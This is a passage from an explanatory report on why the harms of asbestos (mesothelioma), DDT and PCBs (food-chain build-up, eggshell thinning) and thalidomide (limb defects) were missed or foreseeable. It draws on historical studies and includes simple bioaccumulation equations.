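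A few specialists had seen part of the pattern before 1959, the agency's date for the end of ignorance, but only among people already known to have an asbestos disease. In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors had reported individual mesotheliomas in people exposed to asbestos. Wagner and colleagues cite several, including two from a Canadian mine that Cartier had mentioned in 1952. In 1955, Jacob and Bohlig reviewed the literature on cancer in people with asbestosis and noticed a disproportionate number of mesotheliomas.

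### How the known diseases hid the unknown one

In the dustiest jobs, workers often died too soon to develop mesothelioma. In 1899 the London physician Montague Murray saw a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for some fourteen years. The man said that nine others from the same room had died at around thirty. If he started at 19 and mesothelioma took the average forty years to develop, it would have appeared when he was about 59. The most heavily exposed workers were presumably at the highest risk of the cancer, so asbestosis was killing the people in whom doctors would have been most likely to notice it.

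Wagner and colleagues met the same problem among miners. They found no mesothelioma in the lungs of 24 men with asbestosis from the Lydenburg district, in another part of South Africa, or of 20 asbestos miners from the Cape. The Lydenburg men had all died while still employed, most after fairly short service. A researcher who looked only at miners' lungs could easily have concluded that asbestos did not cause the tumour.

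The age of the industry also mattered. Production in the Kuruman district had begun by 1908, and prospectors took up many claims in the asbestos hills between 1916 and 1918. Forty years later, between 1956 and 1958, the cases were coming to light.

The choice of whom to study also made mesothelioma harder to find. Merewether and Price examined only current workers, so they missed anyone who had already left through ill health, and they were very unlikely to find a disease that usually appears forty years after first starting work. Later British figures had a similar gap. Selikoff (1964), a paper by the New York physician who did much to confirm the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, cites the Factory Department's review of all 365 deaths with asbestosis in its files from 1924 to 1955. Sixty-five of them, or 17.8 per cent, also had cancer of the lung or pleura. The figure does not separate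 the two cancers, and the files left out anyone who had developed mesothelioma without asbestosis.

Doctors also mistook the tumour for other diseases. It often causes fluid to collect around the lung, as tuberculosis does, and one of Wagner's patients was treated for tuberculosis for six months before a biopsy showed the cancer. Her doctors learned only later that she had grown up in the asbestos belt and that her father, a former miner, had died of the same tumour.

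Even with a tissue sample, pathologists disagreed about whether a tumour in the pleura had started there. In 1924 H. E. Robertson argued that malignant tumours never start in the pleura and only spread there from elsewhere. R. A. Willis, who wrote a textbook on tumours, took the same view in 1948 and 1953, and so did two British doctors as late as 1957. The tumour's varied appearance added to the difficulty, since some samples look like the cells that line organs, some like connective tissue, and many like both. Other researchers had grown the cells in culture and found evidence that they came from the pleura. But a pathologist who agreed with Robertson would record a secondary cancer from an unknown source, and such records would not show that a separate disease was becoming more common.

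### Dust limits for the wrong disease

Merewether and Price's results implied that people could work safely with asbestos if they breathed little enough of it. That was reasonable for asbestosis, which usually takes ten or more years of exposure. So the 1931 regulations dealt with the dustiest parts of manufacturing. In a letter that year, quoted in a UK Supreme Court judgment, the Home Secretary proposed to protect workers in "certain processes involving exposure to asbestos dust". The rules did not protect factory workers' families or the insulation workers who used the finished products.

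Mesothelioma has a different dose-response relation from asbestosis. A few months of exposure may be enough to cause it, and nobody has found a level below which the risk disappears. A limit that prevents nearly all asbestosis may therefore still allow many cases of mesothelioma. The 1969 regulations set a limit of two fibres per millilitre of air, which took no account of lung cancer or mesothelioma. The limit was also too high to protect workers adequately from asbestosis. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one in ten workers would develop it at that level.

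Falling dust levels also made it easy to argue that the danger was over. When Murray described his patient to a government inquiry in 1906, he said that factories now took considerable trouble over the dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The inquiry did not add asbestos to its list of causes of industrial disease. Gee and Greenberg trace the same argument through the rest of the century and call the underlying problem the "latency lacuna". Mesothelioma in a worker who started under the new rules of 1931 would, on average, appear in about 1971. By then the factory would have reduced its dust again, and its managers could say that the case reflected the bad conditions of forty years earlier. They might be right, but nobody could tell for another forty years. In 1964 the Rochdale company's doctor and his colleagues presented a study of workers in the regulated areas of the factory,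 which they thought might show that the hazards to life had been "completely eliminated", although it was much too early to say that about mesothelioma.

### Deaths and bans today

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, recorded 2,146 mesothelioma deaths in 2024, the latest year available (*Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026*). That was down from 2,255 in 2023 and an average of 2,508 a year between 2011 and 2020, but still many times the number in the early 1970s. HSE expects annual deaths to keep falling through the 2030s. The figures by period in HSE's *Mesothelioma mortality statistics by geographical area for Great Britain, 2026* add up to about 75,000 deaths from 1981 to 2024. Asbestos now causes around 5,000 deaths a year when lung cancer and asbestosis are included, according to HSE's *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain,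 2026*.

Most people now dying of mesothelioma breathed asbestos dust between 1950 and 1980, and many never worked in an asbestos factory. The Health and Safety Executive cites a study that attributes about 46 per cent of cases among men born in the 1940s to building work, and 17 per cent to carpentry alone. Another study found that only about a third of women's cases in the 2000s came from their own work or from living with an asbestos worker. The rest were probably caused by low background exposure, for example from asbestos in the buildings where people lived and worked.

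France banned asbestos in 1997 and Britain in 1999, and the European Union gave its member states until 2005 to follow. Canada challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2001. The judges found no known safe threshold, and no proof that "controlled use" protected workers. There is still no worldwide ban. The British Safety Council's 2019 opinion piece *Climate change* named China, Russia and Brazil as countries where companies were still mining asbestos. Bans on new use also leave asbestos in existing buildings, where drilling into it or removing it can release fibres.

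### Was asbestosis reason enough to act?

Regulators arguably had enough reason to control asbestos strictly without knowing about mesothelioma. By 1930 officials knew that the dust scarred people's lungs and sometimes killed them. *Too little, too late?* (Bartrip, 1998) also describes the mineral as virtually indestructible. The European Environment Agency suggests that when one harmful property of a substance comes to light, regulators should suspect less obvious ones. It points out that early, visible harm preceded later surprises with asbestos, benzene, radiation and PCBs, although not with CFCs or BSE. Gee and Greenberg argue that stronger action against asbestosis would at least have reduced the number of cancers.

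The objection is strong for people who worked with asbestos products. Selikoff examined 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years of exposure and found asbestosis in 339. Concern about asbestosis alone would have justified extending the 1931 rules to such workers and enforcing them, yet the authorities brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Substitutes also existed for some uses, since many American oil refineries had mineral wool insulation in the 1940s and 1950s. Even Bartrip, who defended the 1931 regulations, concedes in *Rejoinder*, his reply to critics, that with hindsight they covered too few processes and people.

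The case that controls aimed at asbestosis could have prevented mesothelioma is much weaker for people who breathed only a little dust. Merewether and Price had found no asbestosis in anyone with less than four years in the industry, so a conscientious official in 1931 had little reason to worry about a child who played on a mine dump for a few summers. Protecting that child would have taken something close to a ban, or at least controls on mines and waste that went well beyond what asbestosis seemed to require. Tighter rules for factories and builders might have helped unintentionally, by making asbestos more expensive and so less common, but it's hard to say how much.

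When asbestos came into commercial use around 1880, nobody had proposed that it could cause mesothelioma, and the knowledge needed to infer this did not exist. The same seems true of 1931, so until then this was societal ignorance. By 1955, the published evidence included a 1933 description of thickened patches on the pleura of people with asbestosis, Doll's evidence that the dust caused lung cancer, and scattered reports of mesothelioma. Someone could plausibly have inferred the link from these a few years before Wagner did, though many doctors had a reason not to try because the tumour's existence was disputed. British officials had access to Wagner's evidence from 1960 and to broad expert agreement from 1964, so ignorance cannot explain the limit they set in 1969.

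## How did DDT and PCBs reach harmful levels far from where they were used?

DDT and PCBs dissolve easily in fat and hardly at all in water, and living things break them down very slowly. Animals therefore absorb them faster than they get rid of them, and predators take in what their prey has stored. Wind and water carry both chemicals as far as the Arctic. When PCBs and DDT came into use, no one seems to have proposed that food chains would concentrate them, although the facts needed to predict this for DDT were in print by about 1945. Nothing then known suggested that DDT would also thin birds' eggshells.

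### Persistence as a selling point

Mass production of PCBs began in 1929. They replaced products that were bulkier, less stable and more flammable, according to Koppe and Keys in the agency's chapter *PCBs and the precautionary principle*. Manufacturers used PCBs mainly in transformers and capacitors, and later added them to paints, sealants, hydraulic fluids and carbonless copy paper.

Chemists first made DDT in 1873, but it had no use until 1939, when the Swiss chemist Paul Müller found that it kills insects. It became famous in Naples, where health teams treated 1.3 million people with it in three weeks and had a typhus epidemic under control by January 1944. Müller won a Nobel Prize in 1948. Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues point out in *DDT*, the agency's 2013 chapter, that the speaker who presented the prize praised the insecticide's persistence. He also mentioned that flies were becoming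 resistant to it, but only as a reason to develop new insecticides.

### From water into fat

Chemists measure how much more readily a substance dissolves in fat than in water by shaking it with water and octanol, an oily alcohol that behaves much like body fat. After the liquids separate, the concentration in the octanol divided by the concentration in the water gives the octanol-water partition coefficient, or *K*ₒw. This coefficient is in the millions for DDT. For PCBs, a family of 209 possible compounds, it ranges from tens of thousands to more than a hundred million and rises with the number of chlorine atoms.

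A fish passes a great deal of water over its gills, and any DDT in the water tends to cross into the blood and settle in the fat. If *C* is the concentration in the fish and *C*w the concentration in the water, then

d*C*/d*t* = *k*₁*C*w − *k*₂*C*

where *k*₁ is the rate of uptake and *k*₂ the rate of loss. The concentration in the fish stops rising when uptake equals loss. At that point the ratio of the two concentrations is the bioconcentration factor, which covers uptake from water alone:

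BCF = *C* / *C*w = *k*₁ / *k*₂

The BCF is roughly the fraction of fat in the body multiplied by *K*ₒw. A fish that is 5 per cent fat would concentrate a substance with a *K*ₒw of one million about 50,000-fold. Real values are often lower, because animals break down some of the substance and some of it clings to particles in the water. In a student project, *Concentration of C-DDT by a marine planktonic copepod*, Baumgartel kept tiny crustaceans in seawater with radioactive DDT. Within 24 hours they had concentrated it about 10,000-fold, and they were still taking it up in experiments that lasted ten days. They also absorbed DDT from the algae they ate.

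Animals convert DDT mainly into DDE, which is even more persistent. In white pelican eggs from the Klamath Basin in California, levels of DDT and the related compound DDD fell between 1969 and 1981, while levels of DDE and PCBs did not change significantly, according to *Organochlorine chemical residues in white pelicans and western grebes* (1985).

### Up the food chain

A predator burns most of its food for energy but keeps much of the DDT in it. If a young bird eats ten kilograms of fish for every kilogram it gains, and loses none of the DDT, the concentration in its body ends up ten times that in the fish. The concentration can rise again when another animal eats the bird. This process, called biomagnification, adds to the bioconcentration from water at the bottom of the food chain.

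To estimate it, researchers measure the concentration *C* in the fat of many species and give each species a trophic level, TL. Plants are at level 1, animals that eat plants at level 2, and so on. They then fit a straight line through the results:

log₁₀ *C* = *a* + *b* × TL

The trophic magnification factor is TMF = 10ᵇ, the average multiplication at each level. A value above 1 means that the substance biomagnifies.

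Woodwell, Wurster and Isaacson (1967), in *DDT Residues in an East Coast Estuary*, sampled plants and animals around a Long Island salt marsh. The concentration of DDT and its breakdown products ranged from 0.04 parts per million in plankton to 75 in a ring-billed gull, 1,875 times as high. If the gull fed three levels above the plankton, the concentration rose about 12-fold with each level (*b* = log₁₀(1,875) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.09, TMF ≈ 12). If it fed four levels above, the TMF would be between 6 and 7.

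Both figures are rough, because each rests on only two samples, one of them the highest reading in the study, and uses concentrations in whole bodies instead of fat. A gull may also have fed elsewhere. But the pattern did not depend on that one bird, since Woodwell and colleagues found 10 to 100 times as much DDT in birds as in fish. This is partly because fish, unlike birds, can lose some of their DDT to the water through their gills. The highest levels approached those in animals dying of DDT poisoning.

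Clear Lake in northern California was an earlier and more visible example. In 1949 the local mosquito abatement district treated the lake with DDD to kill swarms of gnats, and it used stronger doses in 1954 and 1957. Officials calculated the lake's volume and kept the concentration in the water to about 0.02 parts per million at most, which seemed too low to harm fish. The gnats died, but so did many western grebes, diving birds that eat fish. Time's *Return of the Grebe* reports that the breeding population fell from 1,000 pairs to 20.

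Investigators looked for an infectious disease, found none, and then had the birds' fat analysed. Hunt and Bischoff, biologists for the state of California, reported in 1960 that the fat contained about 1,600 parts per million of DDD, or 80,000 times the highest concentration in the water. Plankton had about 5 parts per million. Comparing whole plankton with pure grebe fat somewhat exaggerates the effect of the food chain, and mercury from an old mine on the shore may also have harmed the birds. Still, officials could infer almost nothing about the grebes' dose from the dose they had carefully calculated for the water.

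### *Silent Spring* and the discovery of PCBs in wildlife

Two years later, the biologist Rachel Carson described Clear Lake to a very large audience in *Silent Spring* (1962), along with dying robins, poisoned rivers and failing eagle nests. Most of her evidence was already in journals that few people outside wildlife biology read. She argued that people were spreading long-lasting poisons without knowing their effects over a lifetime, and that the public had a right to know about it. She did not ask for an end to all insecticides. President Kennedy ordered an inquiry, and in 1972 the United States cancelled nearly all uses of DDT.

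Parts of Carson's account are now out of date. Bouwman and colleagues note that she recommended insecticides from plants, such as the pyrethrins, as less toxic, but that researchers have since found health concerns even with their synthetic relatives. She also did not know about eggshell thinning, though she described the reproductive failure it helped cause.

Her book led indirectly to the discovery of PCBs in wildlife. In 1964, less than a year after the Swedish translation appeared, Sweden's government paid for a laboratory at Stockholm University to look for DDT in the environment. The chemist Sören Jensen used gas chromatography there, which separates a sample into its components, along with the same type of sensitive detector that Lovelock later used to measure CFCs. His samples from white-tailed sea eagles contained DDT and also produced signals he couldn't identify.

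Jensen found much more of the unknown substances in eagles than in fish from the same areas, so they must persist in living tissue. Boiling in concentrated sulphuric acid did not destroy them. He also found them in museum feathers from the 1940s, before DDT was common in Sweden, so they could not simply be a product of DDT. They turned out to be PCBs. Bouwman and colleagues date the identification to 1966, while Koppe and Keys write that Jensen detected the molecules that year and needed two more years to prove what they were. His full results, published in 1969, showed high levels of PCBs in much of the Baltic's wildlife.

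PCBs had been in mass production for 37 years before anyone reported finding them in the environment, whereas the damage from DDT came to light within about fifteen years of its general use. Bouwman and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. People sprayed DDT outdoors on purpose, so no one was surprised to find it there, but PCBs were supposed to stay inside equipment. DDT's best-known victims were also birds, which many people watch. PCBs did most harm to fish-eating mammals such as seals, and the only people who saw seals regularly were fishermen, who mostly regarded them as competitors. By the 1970s nearly 80 per cent of female seals in the Baltic were infertile. Damage to the womb was associated with high levels of contaminants, especially PCBs, although the seals also carried a lot of DDT.

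### Thin eggshells

Derek Ratcliffe, a British government ornithologist, had been finding broken eggs in peregrine falcons' nests since the early 1950s. To learn whether the shells had changed, he examined old egg collections. He could not measure the thickness of an intact shell directly, so he used an index, the shell's weight divided by its length times its breadth, to compare eggs of different sizes. The index hardly changed for decades, then dropped abruptly around 1947, soon after DDT came into general use. Peregrine shells from later years were about 19 per cent lighter for their size.

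Ratcliffe published this in 1967. The following year, Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson reported that the eggshells of three declining American birds of prey had also thinned by at least 19 per cent, again starting in 1947. They also found that, among herring gull eggs from five states, those with more DDE had thinner shells. Timing and correlation alone could not rule out some other post-war change as the cause, but feeding experiments soon removed much of the doubt. Captive mallards and kestrels that ate DDE laid eggs with thinner shells.

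A bird builds an eggshell in less than a day, from calcium and carbonate that its shell gland draws from the blood. DDE reduces this supply. The best-supported explanation is that it blocks the gland's production of prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that help move calcium and carbonate into the shell. The mother can look healthy and lay the usual number of eggs, but the eggs then crack under her weight or lose too much water.

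Birds of prey declined because of direct poisoning as well as thin eggshells. In Britain, the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin killed many adults, and these deaths may have reduced the peregrine population more than broken eggs did.

### The Arctic and human milk

DDT and PCBs can travel long distances through the air. Cox, writing for a Californian fisheries programme in the early 1970s, cited an estimate that half of the DDT applied to crops may eventually evaporate. In one study of an agricultural plot, 35 per cent of the DDT released did not come down to crop height. Both chemicals evaporate more readily in warm places and settle out of the air in cold ones. A molecule may travel north in several stages, evaporating again each time the weather warms.

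*DDT Residues in Pacific Sea Birds* (Risebrough, Menzel and colleagues, 1967) reported that species of the open ocean could accumulate high concentrations of DDT residues. Until then, researchers had usually attributed high levels in marine animals to nearby pollution. By the mid-1990s, according to Koppe and Keys, surveys had detected PCBs and DDT in every sample of lake and river sediment from sites between Alaska and Russia. The amounts were tiny, but Arctic animals carry a lot of fat, and biomagnification is especially strong in food chains of such animals.

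People who eat seals and whales feed near the top of these chains. In the 1980s Éric Dewailly, a public health researcher in Quebec, compared breast milk from women in the south of the province with milk from Inuit women in the Arctic, whom he chose because he thought the Arctic was unpolluted. The Inuit women's milk had about five times as much PCB. A breastfed infant is in effect one level higher in the food chain than its mother. The first child receives the most, because the mother passes on part of what she has stored over her life.

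### What laboratory tests missed

Researchers usually put a measured amount of the chemical in the feed of rats or dogs and looked for illness over weeks or months. In one human study, Wayland Hayes of the US Public Health Service gave volunteer prisoners up to 35 milligrams of DDT a day for as long as 18 months. He reported in 1956 that it had done them no evident harm. Such results were good evidence that DDT does not readily poison an adult who swallows it. But the experimenters chose the doses, so the tests could not show how much DDT a grebe would get from the fish it ate.

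Short tests also underestimate how much an animal will eventually store. Under the equation for uptake and loss, an animal reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−*k*₂*t*) of its final concentration by time *t*. An animal that takes a year to lose half its load will have reached only about 16 per cent of its final level after 90 days of exposure.

Tests could also mislead if they used the wrong species. Chickens and quail are convenient laboratory birds, but DDE barely affects their eggshells, while ducks and birds of prey are very sensitive to it. Even a careful breeding test on hens might therefore have cleared DDT. To find the effect, a toxicologist would also have needed a reason to feed birds DDE and measure their eggshells.

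With PCBs, the substance in the test was often not the one that wild animals ate. Commercial PCBs are mixtures, and the position of the chlorine atoms in each compound affects how toxic it is. Some of the compounds are flat enough to act on the body as dioxins do. Toxicologists multiply the concentration *C*ᵢ of each by its potency relative to the most toxic dioxin, the toxic equivalency factor TEFᵢ, and add up the results:

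TEQ = *C*₁ × TEF₁ + *C*₂ × TEF₂ + …

As PCBs move up the food chain, animals break down some compounds faster than others. If 1 per cent of a mixture is highly toxic, and animals keep all of that but lose two-thirds of the rest, 34 of every 100 grams remain, and each gram is almost three times as toxic as before. Something like this apparently happened in the Great Lakes. Koppe and Keys cite an experiment in which mink that ate contaminated fish suffered as much liver and reproductive damage as mink that ate three times as much PCB in the form of Aroclor 1254, a commercial mixture. The fish also contained other pollutants, so changes in the PCBs may not explain the whole difference.

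Heating PCBs can also produce dibenzofurans, which are much more toxic. In 1968 about 1,800 people in Japan fell ill after eating rice oil contaminated with PCBs, apparently from a leaking heating pipe. A test of fresh PCBs would not have included any dibenzofurans formed by heating.

### What people knew at the start

Whether anyone could have foreseen these harms depends on the effect. In the table, the adoption date is 1929 for PCBs and 1945 for DDT, the year DDT went on general sale.

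| Effect | First proposal | Were the pieces available at adoption? | Did decision-makers have them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDT poisons fish and birds directly | By 1946 | Yes | Yes |
| DDT builds up along food chains | Late 1950s | Yes, in separate fields | Some of them |
| DDE thins eggshells | 1967 | No | No |
| PCBs harm exposed workers | By 1937 | In part, from related chemicals | Industry probably did |
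| PCBs build up in wildlife | 1966 | In part | Some of them |

American wildlife officials worried about DDT from the beginning. In 1946 Clarence Cottam and Elmer Higgins of the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service published field and laboratory tests on birds, fish and other animals, with advice on limiting the damage. Carson, who also worked there, had offered *Reader's Digest* an article about such tests in 1945, but the magazine turned it down. After further studies in 1947, the Service warned that laboratory toxicity might not show a product's full effect in the field. The food-chain effect it had in mind was that an insecticide could starve fish by killing the insects they ate, not that fish could be contaminated by eating those insects.

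Scientists also learned early that DDT is stored in fat. In 1945 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration reported in *Science* that dogs stored DDT in their fat and passed it into their milk, and by 1951 researchers had found it in human fat and milk. Ecologists had been describing food chains since the 1920s. A substance that lasts, stays in fat and passes from one animal to another in food ought to build up in predators. This may look obvious only in hindsight, but people at the time did have a reason to make the inference. Restrictions on using DDT inside dairies began as early as 1948, so officials were already thinking about one way it could get into food. They seem not to have considered whether it could also get into the food of animals in lakes and forests. The build-up was conceivable when DDT went on sale, although no one had thought of it.

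Eggshell thinning was much closer to a harm that nobody knew enough to foresee. It happened because a breakdown product of DDT affected one gland in certain kinds of bird, and no finding published by 1945 suggested that it would.

The early warning about PCBs came from harm to workers. Doctors had described chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease, among workers in the chlorinated chemicals industry by 1899. In 1936 several workers at the Halowax Corporation in New York developed it, and three died. Autopsies on two of the three showed severe liver damage. Cecil Drinker of Harvard found similar damage in rats, and presented his results in 1937 to a meeting that included Halowax, the PCB manufacturer Monsanto, General Electric and public health officials. The workers had also handled chlorinated naphthalenes, so PCBs may not have caused the deaths. The European Environment Agency suggests that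 people might have taken the warning from the animal results more seriously.

The early warning about PCBs concerned people who breathed or touched them at work. Stricter factory hygiene would have been a reasonable response, but it would not have kept PCBs out of the Baltic. In 1929 the makers knew that PCBs were oily and very stable, but nobody had yet seen a synthetic chemical accumulate in wildlife, and no instrument could have detected traces of PCBs in an eagle. By 1960 ignorance was much harder to justify. Clear Lake had shown that a persistent, fat-soluble chlorine compound could accumulate in wildlife, and anyone familiar with PCBs could have asked whether they were escaping too. But the evidence was in wildlife journals, and the people who dealt with PCBs were electrical engineers and industrial doctors.

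### DDT against malaria

DDT's benefits were very large. In the malaria eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, teams sprayed it on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after feeding. The parasite needs around 12 days inside a mosquito before it can infect anyone, so spraying works if most mosquitoes die before then. Sri Lanka had millions of malaria cases a year just after the Second World War and recorded only 17 in 1963. Cases climbed back into the hundreds of thousands after it stopped routine spraying.

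The dates don't fit well with some critics' claim that Carson and the American ban caused later malaria deaths. The global campaign against malaria ended in 1969, three years before the ban, and Bouwman and colleagues give resistant mosquitoes as one of the reasons. The ban also did not stop other countries from spraying houses. American use of DDT peaked at roughly 36,000 tonnes in 1959, most of it on farms and forests, whereas spraying an average house takes about 64 to 128 grams a year. Ending farm use removed most of the threat to wildlife, probably helped to slow resistance, and did little harm to malaria control.

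Indoor use is harder to judge. South Africa switched from DDT to pyrethroids for malaria control in 1996. A mosquito species that resisted pyrethroids but not DDT then returned, serious outbreaks followed, and cases fell again once the government went back to DDT. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants in force since 2004, therefore lets countries use DDT against disease-carrying insects when they have no suitable alternative. Bouwman and colleagues estimated this use at more than 5,000 tonnes a year in the 2000s, 82 per cent of it in India. A later estimate, for 2014, was about 3,800 tonnes. Resistance to DDT is now widespread in India and sub-Saharan Africa, which weakens the case for using it.

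People in sprayed houses also absorb DDT, mostly through home-raised food such as chickens. One South African study found that mothers in sprayed villages were 33 per cent more likely to have a son with a defect of the genitals or urinary tract. In California, women with high DDT levels in stored blood samples had five times the breast cancer risk of those with low levels, but only if they were 14 or younger when DDT came on the market in 1945. These studies do not prove that DDT caused the harm, and other research has had mixed results. In a village with severe malaria and no effective substitute for DDT, the known danger of the disease probably still outweighs these possible harms. Similarly, Bouwman and colleagues would keep DDT for such places and look for ways to reduce people's exposure.

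### What remains

DDT is slowly disappearing from places that stopped using it. *Temporal trends and spatial distribution of DDT in bivalves* used samples of mussels and oysters from 1996 to 2009, taken at more than 300 sites on the American coast, and found that concentrations fall by half every 10 to 14 years. The highest levels were still near old factories and areas of heavy use. White-tailed eagles and grey seals have recovered strongly in the Baltic since the bans.

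PCBs are proving harder to get rid of because so many are still in old equipment and buildings. The Stockholm Convention set targets of removing them from electrical equipment by 2025 and managing the waste safely by 2028. In 2022, Lisa Melymuk and other researchers estimated that over 10 million tonnes of material containing PCBs remained worldwide, and that at most 30 per cent of countries were on course to meet the 2028 target.

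Killer whales have some of the highest PCB levels because they live long and eat at the top of the food chain. One of them, Lulu, died off western Scotland in 2016 after getting tangled in rope. She belonged to a small group that had produced no known calf in more than twenty years. Her fat contained 957 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram, over 20 times a level that researchers associate with severe reproductive failure in seals. Jean-Pierre Desforges and colleagues calculated in 2018 that PCBs could threaten the survival of more than half of the world's killer whale populations over the next century. That forecast is uncertain, partly because nobody can run feeding experiments on killer whales, so the researchers had to use some dose-response data from mink.

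## Was thalidomide's harm to unborn children inconceivable in the 1950s?

Harm to unborn children was conceivable in the 1950s. By 1957, when thalidomide went on sale as a sedative in West Germany, researchers had shown that a poor diet, an infection or a drug could damage a fetus. The developer of another sedative had already tested that drug on breeding rats. Nobody could have predicted that thalidomide in particular would stop limbs from growing, and the animal tests of the time might have missed this effect. But its makers told pregnant women that they could take it, even though they hadn't tested whether it was safe in pregnancy.

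### A sedative that seemed safe

Many sleeping pills of the 1950s were barbiturates, which can kill in an overdose. Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, thought it had found something safer. In 1956 its researchers reported that mice survived more than 5,000 milligrams of thalidomide per kilogram of body weight, whereas 300 milligrams of the barbiturate phenobarbitone per kilogram killed half the mice given it. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits also seemed to tolerate thalidomide for 30 days.

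Botting (2002), in *The History of Thalidomide*, calls this work superficial even by the standards of the time. Botting was defending animal research, so had a reason to blame poor testing, but the gaps are easy to see. The researchers knew that thalidomide hardly dissolves in water, yet they never measured how much of it reached the animals' blood. The first clinical report covered 300 patients, had no placebo group and did not say how long the treatment lasted. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, which sold the drug in Britain and the Commonwealth, suspected that his animals had survived because they absorbed so little of it. He later gave mice finely ground thalidomide in sugar solution, similar to a syrup that Grünenthal was selling for children, and found it highly toxic.

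Grünenthal launched thalidomide as Contergan in October 1957, according to *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018). Customers needed no prescription. Because rodents tolerated large doses, the company claimed that the drug was completely safe, even for pregnant women with morning sickness. A 1958 advertisement in *The Lancet*, which *The New York Review of Books* quotes, stated that the British version, Distaval, had "no known toxicity". Companies eventually sold thalidomide in 46 countries.

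The first sign of trouble was nerve damage. In October 1959 a German neurologist asked Grünenthal whether Contergan could have harmed the nerves of three patients who had taken it for a year. The company replied that it knew of no such side effects, although doctors and pharmacists had been reporting cold hands and feet, tingling and dizziness since April. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases.

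### How Lenz and McBride found the cause

The first affected child was born in December 1956, before the drug's launch. The father worked for Grünenthal and had received sample tablets for his wife. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist described a baby with phocomelia, in which the long bones of the limbs are missing or very short. He found no earlier case in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children, which went back to 1913. By August 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz estimated that severe defects of the long bones had become ten times as common in his city, and perhaps a hundred times as common in some other towns.

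Doctors were looking for a common cause but kept missing it. Lenz asked one family which drugs the mother had taken, and they listed ten, but not Contergan. Another paediatrician, Weicker, found it in five of his 20 cases, but someone had wrongly told him that Americans used thalidomide widely. He dropped the idea because the United States had no phocomelia epidemic. If he had known that the drug was not on sale there, the absence of an epidemic would have strengthened his suspicion.

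In November 1961 Lenz learned that two more mothers had taken Contergan. He wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November and presented his findings at a conference in Düsseldorf two days later. According to Sydney University Press, 41 of the 46 mothers he had asked about had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy.

William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had made the connection sooner. Between 4 May and 8 June 1961, three babies with similar limb defects were born at his hospital, which delivered about 4,000 babies a year and where he had never seen the condition before. Their mothers' notes had one drug in common, Distaval, and on 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. He twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test it on animals, but the professor thought the evidence too weak to justify the cost. McBride reported in a letter to *The Lancet*, published in December, that almost 20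 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had multiple severe abnormalities. By then the companies had withdrawn it in Germany and Britain.

*Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children and that up to 40 per cent of the severely affected babies died in infancy. About 5,000 of the children were West German. The University of Pittsburgh cites a lower estimate of just over 6,000 injured children worldwide. Nobody knows how many miscarriages the drug caused.

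The James Lind Library's *thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* attributes the discovery of the harm to how visible and rare the abnormality was. The cause might have taken much longer to find if the drug had made a common defect somewhat more common. The harm also appeared far sooner than with mesothelioma, since a mother who took thalidomide in early pregnancy gave birth about eight months later. The epidemic in Germany ended about eight months after the drug was withdrawn, which convinced most of the remaining doubters.

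### A few days in early pregnancy

Thalidomide causes its characteristic defects only when taken between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, when many women don't yet know they are pregnant. The organs and limbs are forming during this period, and the damage depends on the day of exposure. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* links missing outer ears to exposure on days 20 to 24, damaged arms to exposure after day 24, and damaged legs to exposure after day 27. Vargesson cites reports that a single 50-milligram tablet in this period could harm up to half of the babies exposed.

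The narrow window made the cause harder to recognise. Many women had taken thalidomide later in pregnancy and had healthy children. Some mothers of affected children were sure they had never taken it, but several remedies contained it without always listing it. For these reasons, Josef Warkany, probably the leading expert on birth defects at the time, still doubted in April 1962 that thalidomide was the cause.

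Researchers now have a good but incomplete explanation of how thalidomide works. Cells mark unwanted proteins for destruction with a chemical tag, and a protein called cereblon helps select which ones to tag. In 2010 a Japanese team found that thalidomide binds to cereblon. The drug changes which proteins get tagged, so the cell destroys proteins it would otherwise keep.

One of these is SALL4, which switches on genes that an embryo needs to form limbs. In *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4*, Donovan, An and colleagues (2018) treated human embryonic stem cells with thalidomide and two related drugs for five hours and measured the levels of about 10,000 proteins. Only SALL4 fell substantially with all three drugs. People who inherit one faulty copy of the SALL4 gene can have missing thumbs, short arms, and ear and heart defects, and doctors have mistaken some of them for thalidomide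 survivors.

The loss of SALL4 may not account for all the damage, because thalidomide also destroys other proteins and stops new blood vessels from forming. *Augmentation of Pectoral Fin Teratogenicity by Thalidomide* describes evidence that one of the drug's breakdown products, not thalidomide itself, triggers the loss of SALL4.

### Why rats and mice misled

Mice have not shown the typical limb defects even at 4,000 milligrams of thalidomide per kilogram, 8,000 times the dose that harms human embryos, according to *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms*. Donovan and colleagues found two reasons. At one position in cereblon, humans, most monkeys and rabbits have the amino acid valine, while mice and rats have the bulkier isoleucine, which keeps SALL4 from attaching. Mouse SALL4 also differs from the human version. Thalidomide did not destroy it even when the researchers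 put human cereblon into mouse cells. In human cells, thalidomide did destroy mouse SALL4 once the researchers had changed five of its amino acids to match the human protein.

Some later accounts imply that companies tested thalidomide on pregnant rodents and that the results falsely reassured them. For example, Andrews writes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that animal trials showed none of the harm that later emerged in humans. But according to Botting, nobody gave the drug to pregnant animals before people began taking it. Botting's account seems more likely, because the suppliers defended themselves by arguing that companies did not normally do such tests. They would hardly have argued this if their own tests had found no harm. Grünenthal wrongly took rodents' tolerance of large doses as evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

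### What scientists already knew

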